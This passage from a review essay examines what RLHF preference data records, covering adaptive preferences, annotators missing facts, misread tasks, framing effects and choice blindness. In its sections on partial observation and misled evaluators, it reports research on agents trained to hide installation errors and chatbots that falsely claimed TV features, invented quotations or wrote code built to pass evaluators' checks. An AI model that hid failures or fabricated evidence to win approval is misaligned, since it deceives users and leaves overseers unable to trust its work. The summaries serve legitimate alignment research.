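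An ordinal utilitarian uses only people's rankings, with no measure of how much anyone gains or loses. Socially, x is better than y by the wants people have in x, but worse by the wants they have in y. The rankings give no reason to count one set of wants and ignore the other, so Elster concluded that the ordinal utilitarian can make no recommendation. The unanimity axiom has the same problem. If everyone prefers the state they live in, unanimity requires x above y when we collect preferences before industrialisation, and y above x when we collect them afterwards.

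A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of satisfaction, can conclude that society should have stayed as it was, since 10 is more than 6. Elster disagreed because, in his view, industrialisation had released people from adaptive preferences, making them more autonomous as well as more frustrated. He argued that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always count for more than the largest gain in autonomy, since otherwise we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. Cardinal measurement gives more information than rankings, but still not enough, because satisfaction that comes from resignation may measure the same as satisfaction of autonomous wants.

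The strength of the argument depends on what caused the frustration. If the cause was unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, a utilitarian could discount the frustration as the product of false beliefs without mentioning autonomy. Elster replied that even a modest and realistic chance of advancement might cause acute dissatisfaction, but he was unsure of this reply and conceded that it left a gap in his argument.

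Another weakness is that Elster's argument needs people's wants to be autonomous, which his evidence does not show. He inferred that people had been released from adaptation because in y they wanted z, which they could not have. That suggests only that their wants had not adapted to y. Elster accepted that the pursuit of material goods can become an addiction, but simply denied that this had happened so early in industrialisation. His more general conclusion, that "ethics needs history", doesn't depend on this case. If the origin of a preference matters, and you cannot always tell it from the preference itself, then anyone who aggregates preferences has to look beyond them.

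### Nussbaum's three cases

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reached a similar objection by considering the lives of poor women in India. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she asks when people's existing preferences are a good guide to the basic principles a constitution should guarantee.

One of the women, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She found the abuse painful and bad, but she seems to have thought of it as part of a woman's lot, not a violation of her rights. She eventually left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest or waste energy getting upset, because she assumed that none of this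 could change.

In the third case, a group of women in the desert near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered at once that they were cleaner now.

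She used these cases to reject two extreme positions. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences equally and bases social choice on aggregating them. Nussbaum thought this position comes from respect for people but leaves no room to criticise unjust institutions. On this view, if Jayamma accepts unequal pay, she should get unequal pay. The opposite extreme, which Nussbaum called platonism, treats people's wants as irrelevant because they are such unreliable guides to what is just and good. Platonism comes from a concern for justice, but it ignores what people learn from experience. It matters, she argued, that the women near Mahabubnagar were glad of the changes and would not have chosen to go back.

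Nussbaum's middle path starts from a list of central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, such as living a life of normal length. She defends the list with a philosophical argument that does not rest on what people currently want. Desire helps in drawing up the list and gives it some further justification, because people's informed desires should largely agree with it. Governments would have to provide the capabilities, but nobody would have to use them, which she thought answered part of the charge of paternalism. She also confined her argument to basic political principles and allowed that preferences may be valuable guides elsewhere.

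Terlazzo (2014) points out in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum never says exactly what makes a preference adaptive. She does say that adjusting to circumstances is not enough. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to what is possible and spared himself a lifetime of frustration. To distinguish his case from Jayamma's, Nussbaum appeals to a theory of justice, under which people have a right to expect fair treatment at work but no right to fly. She therefore judges a preference largely by what it is for, whereas Elster judged it by how it arose.

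This makes her test easier to apply, since we don't have to reconstruct anyone's past, but it makes the verdict depend on a list of goods that some people reject. Terlazzo objects that even if the state leaves such people free to live as they like, it refuses to recognise their preferences as valuable, and so fails to give them the respect it gives everyone else.

### Did the women's preferences change at all?

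The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks Nussbaum has misread all three cases. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), Baber distinguishes desires from preferences. Baber takes Nussbaum to be treating a desire as a felt craving that causes frustration when unsatisfied. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given all the relevant information. A person can still have a preference after the desire is gone. Baber, on a diet, no longer craves bread and cheese, but would still choose them over vegetables and tofu if they weren't fattening.

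On this account, the fox's preferences never change. He would most like to have the grapes, next to go without them and not feel frustrated, and last to go without them and feel frustrated. Talking himself out of his craving moves him from the last outcome to the second, and he will still jump for the grapes if they come within reach. Similarly, Jayamma would take a better job if anyone offered her one. Vasanti preferred a home with occasional beatings to homelessness, not to safety. She believed, reasonably but wrongly, that those were her only two options, and her own family eventually took her in. The women near Mahabubnagar learned that better conditions were possible and decided they were worth demanding.

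Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change in captivity. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, some hostages grew attached to the robbers, and one hostage begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. She later said her values had changed. Nussbaum reports nothing like this about the women in India, who took better options when they could get them.

Baber is surely right that putting up with something is not the same as preferring it. But the fact that people seize new opportunities does not settle the dispute with Elster. Adaptive preferences in his sense are reversible, so he too would expect the fox to want the grapes again once it could reach them. The fox's later behavior is consistent with either a preference that changed twice or one that never changed.

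Baber's reply also defends utilitarianism better than it defends aggregation, because an aggregation rule counts people's answers as they stand. If well-being depends on what people would choose with all the relevant information, then their actual choices may be poor evidence of it, as Baber accepts, and so may their answers to questions. In some countries, many women tell surveys that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. Baber suggests that some of them are describing the local code, not endorsing it. In Nigeria, the share of women who said such beating was acceptable fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and Baber thinks information about other ways of life probably explains much of the change in such attitudes.

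Bruckner (2009), in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, argues that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth acting on. He uses the person's own appraisal to separate good adaptive preferences from bad ones. Suppose a violinist injures her hand, takes up teaching and comes to prefer it. If she endorses that preference when she thinks about it, its origin in a lost opportunity is no reason to discount it. Bruckner's test still counts against preferences that people disown on reflection. It is less clear how the test should apply when a person's standards have adapted along with her preferences. If Nussbaum is right that Jayamma had no sense of being wronged, Jayamma might well have endorsed her own acquiescence.

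Some philosophers go further and call adaptation a red herring. They argue that if the standard examples are troubling, it cannot be because the preferences in them are adaptive. The child who gives up on flying supports this view, since he adapts and nothing is wrong. Jayamma's case could instead trouble us because her wages were unjust, or because she knew so little about her alternatives. On this view, her preferences may still be a bad basis for social choice, but not because they are adaptive.

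In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that a preference's origins matter, and supplies some of the account of autonomy that Elster lacked. For Colburn, autonomous people decide on their preferences for themselves. Covert influence undermines this, and an influence is covert if the person is necessarily unaware that it explains her preference. The fox is under covert influence because he could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because he could not reach them. A character planner, by contrast, knows that she is changing her preferences. She could even ask someone else to change them by hidden means and remain autonomous, because her decision to ask would not be hidden from her.

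Colburn's account gives Elster's distinction a clearer basis, but it covers fewer cases than Nussbaum wanted. Nussbaum writes that Jayamma knew things would not change and so did not get upset. If she acquiesced for that reason and was aware of it, no covert influence shaped her preferences. Her wages would still be unjust, but we would need some other reason to set her preferences aside.

### Adaptation in an annotator's comparisons

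To find fault with a preference, these philosophers look beyond the ranking itself to how the preference arose, what it is a preference for, what the person would choose with more information, or whether she endorses it and knows its cause. An annotator's comparison does not record any of these facts.

An annotator in Jayamma's position might compare two replies to a worker whose employer pays women less. One reply explains how to live on a low wage, and the other explains how to challenge the employer. She might pick the first because she does not see unequal pay as wrong. She might also pick it because she wants the employer to lose but is sure that a challenge would fail. She may even know from experience that it would, in which case she has given the worker sound advice. The training data would contain the same entry in all three cases.

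In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Sen and Nussbaum for the claim that preferences adapt to what is available, and ask how an AI system should help someone whose preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. A common proposal is to satisfy the preferences a person would have if better informed. They think this works for preference changes that come from learning, but it does not settle what to do about adaptation, which leaves people no better informed.

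They also argue that annotators are usually judging whether a response is good of its kind, not stating preferences about their own lives, because developers ask them whether it is helpful, harmless or truthful. This makes the link to Elster and Nussbaum less direct, but the link remains because people's sense of what is helpful or harmful can also adapt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, such as sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They do not attribute this insensitivity to adaptation, but adaptation is one possible cause, since people who see demeaning material every day, including those it demeans, may stop objecting to it.

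Some resignation would not affect comparisons. An annotator who has come to expect little from AI systems may think better of every response than she once would have. If her opinion of all responses rises by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do her choices. Adaptation changes the learned reward only when it changes those gaps. For example, an annotator whose language AI systems have always handled badly might give up on accuracy in that language and start to choose mainly by politeness. Her comparisons would then train the reward model to give accuracy less weight.

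Elster's no-reversal condition suggests a way to look for adaptation. The annotator could judge a set of pairs, judge them again after some weeks with a system that handles her language well, and judge them a third time after losing access to it. If some of her strict preferences reversed and then returned to what they were, that would point to adaptation; if they stayed reversed, she had probably learned something. Ordinary annotation data contain too few repeated judgments to show either pattern.

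No study appears to have run such a test or measured adaptation in annotators' comparisons in any other way, so nobody knows how large the effect is. It may be negligible for questions about code or arithmetic, where annotators have little to be resigned about. It seems more likely where the prompts concern pay, health care or family life and the annotators have long had poor options.

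## What does a comparison record when the annotator lacks facts or misreads the task?

Even an annotator whose preferences are not adaptive may enter a comparison that she would take back if she knew more. She may be unable to see or judge something that matters about the two responses. Or she may judge them well but answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. More information about the responses would help with the first problem but not the second.

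### Scoring what the annotator believes

AI agents do much of their work out of the user's sight, for example in a terminal or on web pages the user never opens. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what RLHF learns when people judge such work after seeing only part of it.

Let s stand for everything the agent did, and G(s) for how good that was by the annotator's own values. She doesn't see s. She sees a record of it, O(s), such as a log file, and asks herself what could have produced that record. Write B(s′ | O(s)) for the probability she gives to the explanation s′. Her score for the agent's work is the average value of the explanations, weighted by how likely she thinks they are:

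G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all s′.

Her choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula with G_obs in place of G. (A constant that sets how noisy her choices are is left out here.)

P(s ≻ t) = σ(G_obs(s) − G_obs(t))

Standard RLHF assumes that the annotator saw everything, so it treats her choices as evidence about G. If each course of action always produces the same record, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF recovers G_obs, up to a constant, and trains the agent to maximize it. Nothing is wrong with her values, and her choices are consistent apart from random noise, because they all come from one scoring function.

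Lang and colleagues define two ways this goes wrong, both by comparison with the truly best agent. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent looks better overall than the best agent, and the annotator overestimates its work by more on average. In overjustification, she underestimates its work by less, but the work is worth less because the agent gave up real value to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much got done last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Their main theorem is that if RLHF favours an agent that is not truly best, and would not favour the truly best agent, then the favoured agent must show at least one of these faults.

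In one of their examples, an agent has to install a driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Installing only the driver is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, and installing the driver but failing at CUDA is worth −4. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing the error messages. The annotator dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −5. When the log shows only the driver, she can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid it.

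| What the agent does after the driver | True value | Value as it looks |
|---|---|---|
| *CUDA succeeds 50% of the time; she gives 50% to a hidden failure* | | |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| *CUDA succeeds 10% of the time; she gives 90% to a hidden failure* | | |
| Stops | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
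| Tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, she values a log that mentions only the driver at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The true expected value of hiding errors is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but she estimates it as 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. That is higher than the 3.5 she sees from an agent that logs its errors, so training favours hiding them. This is deceptive inflation, and it happens even though she thinks a cover-up is as likely as an early stop. Training would favour logging errors only if she thought a hidden failure was more than five times as likely as an early stop.

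In the second case the annotator is that suspicious, and the agent should stop after installing the driver because CUDA rarely installs. But stopping looks like a cover-up to her, so training favours attempting CUDA even though the attempt will probably fail visibly. This is overjustification, and it lowers real value by 3.5 points. Making annotators more suspicious can therefore replace one fault with the other.

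The model has one annotator, who never changes her mind and doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. If she knew that exactly and reasoned perfectly, the problem would disappear, because she could work out the agent's average value without looking at the log. The theorem holds even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because it concerns only what training rewards.

Lang and colleagues show that correcting for annotators' beliefs sometimes fails too, even when the developer knows what those beliefs are. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so an annotator's comparisons reveal only an average of the values she places on the two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns a very large value to success with errors suppressed can fit her choices perfectly, and an agent trained on it would keep hiding errors. Correcting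 for a simulated annotator's beliefs produced the best behaviour in three of four tests. The exception was the first case in the table, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses the same problem. For cases where annotators fully understand what they see, it suggests the simpler precaution of giving the reward model only what the annotator saw, so that training doesn't treat her comparison as a judgment about details hidden from her.

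Sometimes annotators give ratings before anyone has the missing facts. A shopper can rate a shopping assistant's advice right after the conversation, but will learn whether it was good only after the purchase. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise on products whose features only the chatbot could see. When ratings were given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when neither did. When ratings were given after a simulated outcome, satisfaction and real value rose together. A language model played the customers whose ratings were used in training, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but does not measure how easily real shoppers are fooled.

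### The dispute over misled evaluators

The best-known experiment with real people is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and the model's argument for its answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

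After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were correct barely more often. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
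| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. Evaluators made an effort, using their full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the programs than before.

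Researchers widely took these results as evidence about ordinary RLHF, until Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage. The language model saw only the beginning, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could earn reward only by sounding correct. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

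They then repeated the training with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes, using the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not test the other reading setup or repeat the study with human evaluators.

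Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't check long sources either. This is a reasonable model of a hurried annotator, and close to the situation Lang and colleagues describe. But the paper had presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages. The error rates in the table still come from real people, and they show how poorly a few minutes' checking protects against a fluent argument for a wrong answer, but they are weak evidence about how often normal training produces such arguments. Chandna and colleagues do not doubt that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they point out that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

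### Evaluators and stronger models since 2025

Later work gives a better idea of how well people judge the output of systems in actual use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini, using online research. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was correct 87.7% of the time. (The reference labels came from higher-quality human raters, so a mistake that those raters also missed would count as a correct answer.)

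Taking the majority vote of about five ratings per sentence raised human accuracy only to 80.6%. If five people who are each right 75.1% of the time made their mistakes independently, and all sentences were equally hard, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Much of the error must therefore be shared, and voting can't remove it because a sentence that misleads one rater tends to mislead others.

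People did beat the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least sure, by 71.3% to 60.5%. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only the evidence it had found did not.

When people can't verify a claim, they look for signs that someone else has. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of votes on chatbots that search the web, found that users preferred answers with more citations and hardly cared whether the citations supported the text. The estimated effect on preference was 0.29 for a supporting citation and 0.27 for an irrelevant one. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can hide factual errors.

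But this depends on who is judging and what they are judging. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, and its users clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the claims attached to them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions favoured fewer but more varied citations, and marked down answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. A reader can spot that mismatch without opening a source. Checking whether a source supports the claim takes longer, and the users in *Search Arena* did this badly.

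Whether the judge hears arguments for both sides also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct after a debate. When a single expert argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Ordinary annotation probably falls between these two cases. The annotator sees two responses, and one may correct a mistake in the other, but two responses from the same model may also contain the same mistake.

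### One word, three questions

An annotator who has every fact may still answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Psychologists who design tests distinguish a construct, the thing they want to measure, from an indicator, the question or task they use to measure it. An indicator has measurement invariance if it measures the construct in the same way for everyone who answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF often lacks this property. When annotators are asked which response is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support, and a third for something to act on.

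Suppose someone who has just lost their job asks for help. Reply X thoroughly explains the rules on unemployment benefit. Reply Y is a warm letter that mentions a few of the rules. Reply Z opens with a kind sentence, then lists what to do this week without explaining why. Three annotators agree completely about what each reply contains and how good it is in each respect.

| What "helpful" means to the annotator | Reported ranking |
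|---|---|
| Informative | X > Y > Z |
| Supportive | Y > Z > X |
| Actionable | Z > X > Y |

Two of the three annotators prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Every reply gets 3 Borda points, so Bradley-Terry training gives all three replies the same reward. These data look like a deep conflict of values. But if the instructions had said "choose the reply that the person could act on most easily", all three annotators would have reported the same ranking, Z > X > Y.

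Asking the same question twice can reveal people who have no opinion and answer more or less at random, but not people who consistently misread the question. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given very different ratings to an identical exchange, and attributed only four to confusion about the task or similar measurement failures. That low figure doesn't show that consistent misreadings are rare, because they would produce similar ratings both times and so never appear among such cases. To find them, researchers have to compare how groups respond to particular items, or ask annotators what they took the question to mean.

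The right remedy depends on why annotators disagree. If they hold different values, a developer might train separate reward models for different people or try to represent the disagreement in some other way. If they read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it, because personalising the reward would build three readings of one word into three different systems.

It isn't always clear whether an annotator has misread the task or made a value judgment. Someone who thinks a person in shock needs comfort before information may have understood the word "helpful" and be applying their own view of what helping people involves. An annotator has misread the word only if the developer had a definite meaning in mind and the annotator missed it. If the developer left the word open on purpose, nobody misread it, but the developer still can't treat the answers as judgments on a single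 scale.

### How often do annotators misread the task?

Most direct evidence that people misread annotation guidelines comes from language labelling, where the guidelines define each label and someone can check the result. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students and crowdworkers who marked which features of something a text praises or criticises. It says that clear instructions and a careful interface probably reduced errors, but it still reports "systematic misinterpretations" and concludes that parts of the guidelines were ambiguous.

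*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language using guidelines that did not say whether to mark only explicit evaluations or implied ones as well. The researchers then struggled to assess the labels because they could not tell what the annotators had been looking at. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) notes that projects train new annotators to close the gap between what the guidelines mean and what annotators understand, which suggests that written guidelines are not enough on their own.

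None of these studies concerns preference data, so they give no rate for RLHF. But they suggest that misreadings survive careful instructions, and "choose the more helpful response" is much vaguer than a definition of a sentiment label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, did use preference data. It repeatedly encountered pairs so ambiguous or dependent on context that even trained annotators with a structured protocol could not confidently say which response was better.

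*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on how much disagreement comes from unclear tasks. It uses two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages for each cause add up to more than 100%.

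| Likely cause of disagreement (selected) | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified task here means an unclear request from the user, not unclear guidelines for the annotator. For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Annotators had to guess which the user wanted. In about a fifth of the disagreements, annotators judged the responses against different readings of the prompt.

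Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. That is a fair reading of the table, and it counts against treating dissenting judgments as noise. But the categories describe how the two responses differ, not why the annotators chose as they did. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response's overall helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two of them disagree about a long answer, one may like detail more, or they may have the same tastes but interpret "helpful" differently, one as complete and the other as quick to use. The researchers' labels would be the same either way, so the share of disagreement that comes from misread guidelines remains unknown.

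The figures for errors probably understate how often annotators lack facts. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect, and that people who notice the same error may weigh it differently. An error that only some annotators catch can split their votes, which puts the pair in the sample. But if every annotator misses the error, they may well all agree, and a study of disagreements won't count that pair.

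## How far do wording and presentation create the preference that is recorded?

An annotator can have every relevant fact, understand the question, and still give an answer that depends on how the question is asked. Psychologists were studying frames, the irrelevant features of how a question is presented, decades before anyone trained a language model on comparisons. Some concluded that people often have no preference until a question prompts them to form one.

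### Framing, preference reversal and non-attitudes

The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain result. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain result.

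Nobody answered both versions, so we can't say which individuals would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have answered the two versions differently.

If a developer trained a reward on these answers, majority consistency would require the reward to rank the certain result higher under the first wording and lower under the second.

The way of answering can matter as much as the wording. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second bet. In these preference reversals, two seemingly reasonable ways to find out which bet someone prefers give opposite answers. Slovic later argued that people construct many of their preferences when they are asked, from whatever considerations the question brings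 to mind.

Some people may not have even a constructed preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions barely predicted their answers to the same questions later. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Survey results change a good deal when people can say "I don't know", but annotators who must pick one of two responses don't have that option.

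Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete texts is often easier than giving a view on public policy. They expect annotators to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and less stable ones when the question involves harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

### Experiments on annotators

Researchers can measure how much presentation matters in annotation by varying it while keeping everything else the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five screen layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and the layouts differed only in how they arranged the two questions.

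| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

In the last two layouts, people applied each label more often when it came first, perhaps because they were tired by the second round. The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. They don't treat any of the five sets of labels as the correct one. Models trained on different sets disagreed about new tweets.

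*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of a question changes the preferences people report. Participants first learned a simple driving game with fixed points for each event, so the researchers knew what every path was worth. They then compared pairs of short paths, with one group asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly towards the higher-scoring path. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, though with only nine people per question, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Displaying each path's score, or training people to work it out, had a stronger influence than changing the question.

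These questions differ in meaning as well as wording, since a good decision can turn out badly, so the test did not isolate framing. But "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to choose their own standard, which a more specific question can supply. The game fixed the point values, so the answers changed because people applied those values differently. The researchers see this as an opportunity for developers to word the question to match the learning method's assumptions about the answers.

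The closest parallel to a preference reversal for chatbot responses comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), in which people scored individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared responses in pairs. Across 500 comparisons, the two methods gave different results about 59% of the time. Most of these differences involved a tie under one method and a winner under the other. In 14% of comparisons, the scores favoured one response and the direct comparison favoured the other, which is about a third of the cases in which both methods produced a winner.

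Some of these reversals probably reflect ordinary disagreement between people. Even when everyone used direct comparison, one annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time. The judging method also affected how systems ranked against each other. The team trained one reward model on an AI annotator's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, responses picked by the comparison-trained model beat those of a reference system 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for the score-trained model. When people judged by scoring, the two did about equally well.

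AI judges, the language models that many developers use in place of human annotators, also respond differently depending on whether they compare responses or score them. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), their verdicts on pairs flip more often than their scores do when irrelevant features of style, such as assertiveness or wordiness, change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the responses in each pair almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When they had to choose, they still picked a winner, and often picked a different one when asked again.

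### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues use this psychology to sort annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about what the person values. A constructed preference carries some, but depends on which considerations stood out at the time. A measurement artifact comes from a faulty task or careless reading. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, even if it is not fully settled. The researchers would train on genuine preferences, exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and repair tasks that produce artifacts.

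They tried this on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. It contained 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 136 of them, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical.

| Type | Cases | One person's scores for the same exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
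| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the 57% applies only to them, not to annotations in general. The figure also depends partly on how the researchers sorted the cases. They mostly called a response a non-attitude when they could not think of any preference someone might have about the exchange, so all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that category. But PRISM's participants rated replies within conversations, and they might reasonably score the same polite reply to "thank you" lower after a frustrating conversation than after a useful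 one.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. For 16.7% of the 281 ratings of these pairs, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

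Results differed widely across the three pairs. On two questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. On two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% did, but the average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so these people's scores might have varied just as much if the wording had stayed the same.

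Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in the average, from 79.6 to 64.7. A larger sample would not average out a shift like that, because it moves people in the same direction. But the two prompts may not be fully equivalent. Wanting to maximise a reactor's power output, as in the second prompt, sounds less like sabotage than ignoring alarms, and a single researcher judged that the pairs matched. A follow-up survey on two reworded pairs found a significant shift on one of them, but it had only 15 participants.

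### Choice blindness

People can also be wrong about why they chose something, or even about what they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position, and they justified their choice with differences they thought they saw. In later experiments, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly switched the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

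Wu repeated the trick with annotation. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some comparisons, a new screen showed them the response they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the screen instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. People failed to report 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose a response that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then defended the rejected response, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, as providing "specific and accurate information".

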